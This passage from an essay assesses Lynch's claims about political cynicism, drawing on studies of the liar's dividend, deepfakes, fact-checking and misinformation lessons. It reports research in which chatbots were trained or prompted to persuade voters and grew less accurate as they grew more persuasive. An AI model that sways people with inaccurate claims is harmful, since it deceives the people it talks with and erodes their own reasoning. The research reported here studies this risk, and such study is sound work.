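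Hameleers, van der Meer and Dobber (2024) found that people tend to doubt a deepfake when its message does not fit what they already know of the politician's positions and earlier speeches. Someone who does this is still asking what is true, and is applying a test much like the one Lynch described for the story of the faked Moon landing. The test fails mainly when the forger knows the politician well.

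### Measuring the liar's dividend

The most direct test of the liar's dividend is Schiff, Schiff and Bueno's *The Liar's Dividend* (2023). They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using four real scandals involving American politicians. Most participants read about a scandal, while others watched video of it. They then saw one of several responses from the politician. One kind of false denial stressed that nobody can be sure what is real any more. Another accused political opponents of a smear and called on supporters to rally. The researchers compared support for the politician after these denials with support after other responses, such as silence or an apology.

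Both kinds of denial increased support when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than silence or an apology. According to EGAP's policy brief on the study, *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, the benefit extended to voters outside the politician's party. Partisan loyalty cannot explain that part of the result. The denials were largely ineffective against video evidence, and they did not reduce general trust in the media.

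The experiments support the third step better than the fourth. Falsely calling a story fake can help a politician escape blame, which is the outcome Lynch says propagandists want. But support could also rise because some participants believed the denial, which would be ordinary deception, or because others admired the politician for fighting back. Higher support therefore doesn't show that participants decided nobody could know the truth. The finding about media trust is also a problem for Lynch, although it comes from one denial in one survey, and years of denials might have a larger effect.

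The difference between text and video may not last. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) call the video results inconclusive because there were some signs that blaming opponents worked for video too. They add that the usual explanation, that it is hard to persuade people that authentic video is fake, assumes that people readily believe what they see. Schiff and colleagues released their results in 2023, before anyone with a phone could make realistic video from a written description. If familiarity with such tools makes people less ready to believe what they see, politicians should find video easier to deny. Repeating the experiment today with the same scandals would test this.

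Gavin Wilde, a former US National Security Council official who studies information warfare, thinks fears of this sort regularly go beyond the evidence. In *From Panic to Policy* (2024), he argues that the link between what people see in the media and what they think remains unclear, despite repeated promises that some new technology will decode or control it. He warns that alarm about propaganda makes officials pessimistic about the public and distracts them from the conditions at home that cause distrust. His article is mainly about foreign propaganda, but the point also applies to deepfakes. If citizens distrust their government because it has failed them, removing every fake video would not restore their trust.

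Lynch avoids part of this criticism because his argument does not require deepfakes to change many beliefs. But cynicism is also an attitude, so Wilde's doubts about whether media content changes attitudes apply to it as much as to belief in a false story.

### When AI does change minds

Chatbots are a harder case for Wilde, because researchers have measured how much talking with one changes people's views. About two months before the 2024 US election, Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Nature, 2025). The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points toward Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada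 and Poland, voters opposed to the chatbot's candidate moved by about ten points.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Science, 2025), Hackenburg and colleagues studied what makes chatbots persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing its instructions did so by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual added little. Filling the conversation with factual claims worked best, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A month later, more than a third of the initial effect remained among participants the researchers contacted again.

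Both teams paid volunteers to hold conversations that many voters would never start, so the effect on a real election would probably be smaller, but newer models have replaced the ones they tested. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* (2026), an article in Philosophy and Technology, argues from work in computer science that AI will become far more persuasive than any human within the lifetime of people alive today. The experiments do not establish that forecast.

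The results complicate Lynch's picture of public life. The Twitbookians would not change their view of a candidate because an opponent offered them facts, but many of these participants did, at least a little. They still treated evidence as a reason to think differently, though in a conversation of a few minutes they mostly could not check whether it was real. Propaganda of this kind exploits people's concern for truth and needs them to believe what they hear. It is therefore a different danger from the cynicism Lynch describes, and a country could suffer from either without the other.

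### Trusting nothing and trusting AI

Lynch fears both that people will stop trusting evidence and that they will trust AI without question. These fears are compatible because people can distrust some sources while trusting others. A person may think that every news outlet lies and still ask a chatbot which medicine to take or how to vote.

One attitude may lead to the other. If checking a video against several news reports seems hopeless, asking a chatbot is attractive because it gives one calm answer and isn't obviously partisan. But that answer may be wrong. On the day of Maduro's capture, Wired asked four chatbots about the raid for *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026). Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which looked up current reports, got it right, but ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened. A cynic who relied on either of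 those two that morning would have been confident that one of the best-documented events of the year had not happened.

But the two chatbots that answered correctly also give some reason for hope. A chatbot that finds good sources and shows them to the user makes it easier to sort true from false, and could give people a reason to keep asking. Whether it helps depends partly on whether they look at the sources. Lynch warns against *unquestioning* trust, and a person who uses a chatbot to find a court document and then reads it has kept their epistemic agency.

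The two attitudes damage democratic deliberation in different ways. Reasons no longer persuade cynics. If a citizen produces a recording of a minister taking a bribe, they reply that anything can be faked, and the discussion ends. People who defer to chatbots may appear to exchange reasons well. They cite facts, many of them correct, and may be more polite than the Twitbookians. But they cannot defend or revise what they say without going back to the chatbot, and whoever trains it gains influence over both sides of the argument. Although the lecture that Copilot wrote for Ignatieff imitated his opinions well, he threw it away because delivering it would have meant lying to his audience, who would have thought he had worked out the argument himself.

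Lynch's case against benevolent experts who keep citizens ignorant partly explains what is wrong with depending on chatbots in this way. But nobody forces people to let a chatbot think for them, and most could stop. To show that democracy owes these people something, Lynch would have to argue that a society can deny people basic epistemic respect by making it too easy to give up reasoning for themselves, even if it keeps every school and library open.

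## What Lynch proposes and whether it would work

Lynch mainly proposes heavy public investment in *epistemic infrastructure*, the institutions that produce, check and pass on knowledge, such as schools, the press, courts and science. Shaliakhina reports that in *On Truth in Politics* he urges democracies to support education for everyone regardless of wealth, independent journalism and the responsible use of AI. Skeptic's *Can Politics and Truth Coexist?*, a short summary of the book, also lists a renewed commitment to science and history. The philosopher Lisa Herzog also uses the term, and devotes a chapter of *Citizen Knowledge* (2023) to the epistemic infrastructure of democracy. Lynch also defends professional fact-checking and wants citizens to be intellectually humble.

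These remedies would block different steps of the argument about propaganda, although matching them to particular premises is an inference from Lynch's view. Schools, reporters and fact-checkers address the first premise, that sorting true from false takes a lot of effort or looks pointless. A newspaper that sends someone to count a crowd saves its readers the work. Humility addresses the second premise, that confused people stop asking what is true. Independent journalists and courts also weaken the third, because they can keep using facts against a government after many citizens have stopped. No remedy addresses the fourth premise, since people in power will always want to escape criticism.

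### Meta and the fact-checkers

In January 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced the end of a programme in which outside organisations fact-checked posts. Meta had often shown posts to fewer people once checkers rated them false. It replaced the programme with "community notes", which leave users to correct one another.

In a Psychology Today article quoted by the University of Connecticut's philosophy department, Lynch called the decision "a blow against the very idea of fact-checking" and a problem for democracy, given the size and reach of Meta's platforms.

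Meta said it was protecting free expression. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, said the fact-checkers were politically biased and had "destroyed more trust than they've created", according to Local News Initiative's *Deserted By Fact-Checking* (2025). AEI's *Goodbye and Good Riddance to Meta Fact Checking* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who said that experts, like everyone else, have biases, and that these affected which posts they chose to check. He said too many of those posts were legitimate political speech. AEI's *Why Meta’s Change in Fact Checking Is Good for Democracy* calls the decision a triumph because democracy thrives when people can debate many views freely.

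Kaplan's complaint about selection is serious, because a checker can get every verdict right and still be unfair in choosing what to check. But it is hard to prove. ABC News' *No more fact-checking for Meta* reports that in the first nine months of 2024 the site PolitiFact rated Republican officials' claims "mostly false" 88 times and Democrats' 31 times. Tim Graham of the conservative site NewsBusters sees bias in these figures, but they could also result from Republicans making more false claims.

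Lynch's criticism is also too strong in one respect. Meta has abandoned the view that trained people with published methods should check facts, but it has not abandoned fact-checking altogether, because users who write community notes also check facts. If its only reason for dropping trained checkers is that experts have biases, Meta comes close to the mistake Lynch described in 2019, of concluding that no answer is better than another because it is hard to be certain.

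Lynch's principle of basic epistemic respect also supports the labels in Meta's old fact-checking programme better than its practice of showing labelled posts to fewer people. A label gives readers a reason to doubt a post but lets them judge it for themselves. Reducing the post's reach takes that judgment away, usually without their knowledge. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who started FactCheck.org, told ABC News that successful fact-checking is a way of arguing and not censorship, which is true of labels but harder to say of hidden rankings.

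Limited reach and partisan distrust also restrict what fact-checking can do. Jamieson says that, on its own, it tends to reach people who are already knowledgeable and wary. Meta's programme mattered partly because it showed corrections to other people. In a 2019 Poynter Institute survey, 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers favored one side, while about the same share of Democrats thought them fair. Lynch's argument requires public ways of finding things out that citizens broadly accept as reliable, and much of the American public did not see professional fact-checking that way even before Meta dropped it.

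### Humility and cynicism

Graham told ABC News that his remedy in arguments about media trust is humility. Lynch agrees that people need it, but he asks it of citizens as well as journalists. For Lynch, intellectual humility means treating one's own view of the world as something that other people's evidence and experience could improve. It is the opposite of the arrogance he criticises in *Know-It-All Society*. People can be humble in this sense and keep their convictions, as long as they are willing to correct them.

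A humble person and a cynic may both say they don't know whether a video of a minister taking a bribe is real. The humble person doubts their own grasp of the truth, so they want to hear from someone who can examine the recording. The cynic has no reason to wait for an answer, because they doubt that the truth matters or that anyone could find it.

A propagandist who wants people confused might welcome citizens who doubt their own judgment. Lynch's version of humility offers some protection because it means learning from evidence, and a spokesperson's insistence that a half-empty field was full is not evidence. But humility is little use if only some people practise it, and the partisans who most need to question their own side are the least likely to do so.

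Research on how people judge news gives Lynch indirect support. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined studies of more than 194,000 people in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as much more accurate than false news, so most could tell them apart. Pfänder and Altay suggest working on people's motives rather than their skill, which is what a civic habit of humility would do. They also found that people were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news. A lesson in humility that taught only doubt would widen that gap. People would also have to question their reasons for disbelieving a report, especially one that embarrasses their party.

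### Do the cures cause doubt?

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) report the best-known test of this danger in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. They ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong in the autumn of 2022. Six groups saw two posts on an imitation Facebook page, and a seventh was the control. The posts were fact-checks, tips on reading the news or news reports about misinformation, and each type had two versions. Everyone then rated the accuracy of three true and two false statements on a four-point scale.

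In the United States, fact-checks lowered ratings of the false statements by more than a third of a point, whether they stressed who had made the claim or the claim itself. Those that stressed who had made the claim also lowered ratings of the true statements by about a tenth of a point, while those that focused on the claim had no clear effect on them. In Poland, the pattern for true statements was reversed, with fact-checks that focused on the claim increasing doubt. News reports about misinformation lowered ratings of true statements by about 0.13 points in both countries. In Hong Kong, none of the effects was statistically significant.

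Hoes and colleagues worry that even a small rise in doubt could do more harm than good, because most people see far more true news than false. Only the American fact-checks made participants better at telling the two apart. This gives Lynch some support for defending fact-checkers, but it is also a reason to be careful about general alarm over misinformation, including his own. In a 2024 *Author Correction*, the researchers disclosed funding from Facebook/Meta as a competing interest.

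But the scepticism in these experiments is not yet cynicism. Someone who comes to think a true statement fairly accurate rather than very accurate is still trying to judge whether it is true. Most of the posts did not change people's trust in institutions such as journalism and science, and in the United States all the effects had disappeared a week later. The experiments do not show whether years of such warnings would make people cynical.

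Later work is mixed. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, from 2024, reports that news-reading tips made American adults doubt accurate cancer news as well as inaccurate cancer news. A 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, suggests that some of this doubt may come from the design of the studies, such as using more false items than true ones. An excess of false items cannot explain the results of Hoes and colleagues, who used more true statements than false ones.

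More precise teaching seems to avoid the problem. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) taught some participants about 13 kinds of persuasion common in false claims, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, and reminded them that true claims can use these techniques too. Among 749 Americans, those who had the lesson believed true claims almost exactly as much as those who did not. But the average improvement in telling true claims from AI-written false ones was too small to be statistically significant. The improvement was clearer for claims on unfamiliar topics, at 0.42 points on a seven-point scale. When the researchers gave an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the list of techniques without the reminder, it rated true claims as less believable.

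*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, a 2025 study of fake images, provides similar evidence. It found that brief tips about specific visual flaws helped people detect fakes without making them doubt authentic pictures. Such tips will help less as image generators stop producing those flaws.

These lessons all lasted minutes, while Lynch is asking for years of good schooling. The experiments can help identify what schools should teach, namely particular ways of checking and when to accept a result, but they provide little evidence of how much a whole education would achieve.

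### Fakes that work after exposure

Detecting a deepfake and telling people about it may not stop it from influencing them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 673 people in total. In the first, participants saw a warning that a video was a deepfake, then watched it show a fictional official, John Carter, admitting to taking a bribe. Of these participants, 53% judged Carter guilty because of what the video contained, compared with 12% of a control group that saw a version with noise over the confession. Among the people who accepted that the video was fake, 54% still relied on it.

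In the second experiment, the warning reduced the share of participants who judged Carter guilty on the basis of the fake from 86% to 47%. The third experiment, about a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating meat, gave a similar result. A general reminder that deepfakes exist did not make people any more likely to recognise the fake, but it made them less ready to accept a confession in a genuine video. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore recommend against general warnings.

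Carter was invented for the experiment, so some participants may have judged him as they would a film character, who can be guilty even though every scene is staged. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that the framing of the task may explain part of the result. The same caution applies to the larger follow-up by Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*. In two experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain, a fake witness accused an invented politician of a hit-and-run. A warning reduced the accusation's effect but did not eliminate it. Even warning participants and telling them that the supposed witness had fraud convictions only halved the video's effect. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports another study in which fact-checks repaired only part of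 the damage to a politician's reputation.

These results are a problem for any policy that relies on labels, such as the European Union's requirement that people who publish deepfakes disclose them. They are less damaging to Lynch's case for journalism. Spearing and colleagues suggest that a warning leaves a gap in people's understanding of an event, which they fill with whatever information they have, including the fake. Unlike a label, a reporter who finds out who was driving the car could fill that gap, though the experiments did not test this. The results also suggest a harm that Lynch's remedies for cynicism would not address, because these viewers were still asking whether Carter was guilty but answered with evidence that many of them knew to be worthless.

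### When the institutions are under attack

In a review published in June 2026, Shaliakhina finds Lynch's diagnosis convincing but his remedies unclear. She says his proposals for protecting science and teaching people to deal with AI "remain mere aspirations", because he never fully explains how to carry them out when those in power are deliberately dismantling the institutions needed to do so. A government that benefits from public confusion, for example, is unlikely to fund better reporting on its own actions.

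Lynch could answer that explaining what a democracy owes its citizens is a different task from explaining how to secure it. If respect for every citizen requires schools and a free press, people who lose them have suffered an injustice, and they can take that complaint to courts, voters and local governments. Much epistemic infrastructure is also outside any one government's control, so universities, newspapers and foreign broadcasters can continue some of its work while a national government is hostile.

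This is a fair defence of the ideal, but the practical difficulty is worse than Shaliakhina suggests. Public investment needs public support, and if Lynch is right, many citizens have stopped caring about what that investment would protect. His remedy therefore needs some of the concern for truth that it is supposed to restore. The circularity is only partial, since parents want good schools for many reasons and people read local news to learn about road closures. Private money is not safe either. Meta's decision threatened the income of about 90 fact-checking organisations around the world. Institutions with several sources of income would be harder for anyone to dismantle, and a fuller version of Lynch's proposal would have to say where that money should come from.

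### The catch-22

The philosopher Dan Cavedon-Taylor (2025), in *Deepfakes and Democracy*, raises the possibility that Lynch's reforms could succeed and yet leave voters easier to fool. He begins by asking why deepfakes have badly harmed individuals, most of them women, when he finds no evidence that they have significantly disrupted an election. Poor quality cannot be the reason, because by 2019 criminals had used a cloned voice to cheat a British energy company out of $243,000.

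Cavedon-Taylor argues that politics is already so full of spin and lies that voters believe little of what they see. Deepfakes therefore achieve little, and few people bother to make them. If reform made politicians honest, voters would gradually become more trusting, and deepfakes would become more effective and more worth making. Democracy is therefore in a catch-22, in which politics either stays dishonest or becomes more vulnerable to deepfakes. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason against making politics more truthful, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He presents the scenario as a possibility to prepare for, not a prediction.

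The argument reverses Lynch's view by treating public cynicism as a kind of protection. But the protection is weaker than Cavedon-Taylor suggests. The deepfake about Elizabeth Warren fooled many viewers despite the state of American politics. Cynicism also protects guilty politicians, through the liar's dividend. Cavedon-Taylor himself says it would be bad if voters stopped believing recordings, because recordings help them hold leaders to account.

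He also relies on the idea that trust in honest politicians would spread to political information in general. That is plausible for the reforms he describes, which mainly punish politicians who lie, but Lynch's reforms are mostly about checking information. A voter who trusts a newspaper because it authenticates its videos has no reason to trust an anonymous clip, and the lessons Guo and colleagues tested didn't reduce people's belief in true claims or make them more willing to believe false ones. Cavedon-Taylor replies to a similar objection that exposing a fake doesn't remove the unpleasant association it creates, and Clark and Lewandowsky's results support him. But these associations don't depend on believing the fake, so they would also harm a politician in a cynical society and are no reason to prefer such a society.

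The remaining problem in the catch-22 is timing. Trust might recover faster than people's ability to check what they see, leaving voters exposed to deception in the meantime. Someone who accepted both arguments would therefore build up newsrooms, schools and ways of authenticating recordings before encouraging people to trust what they see in politics again.
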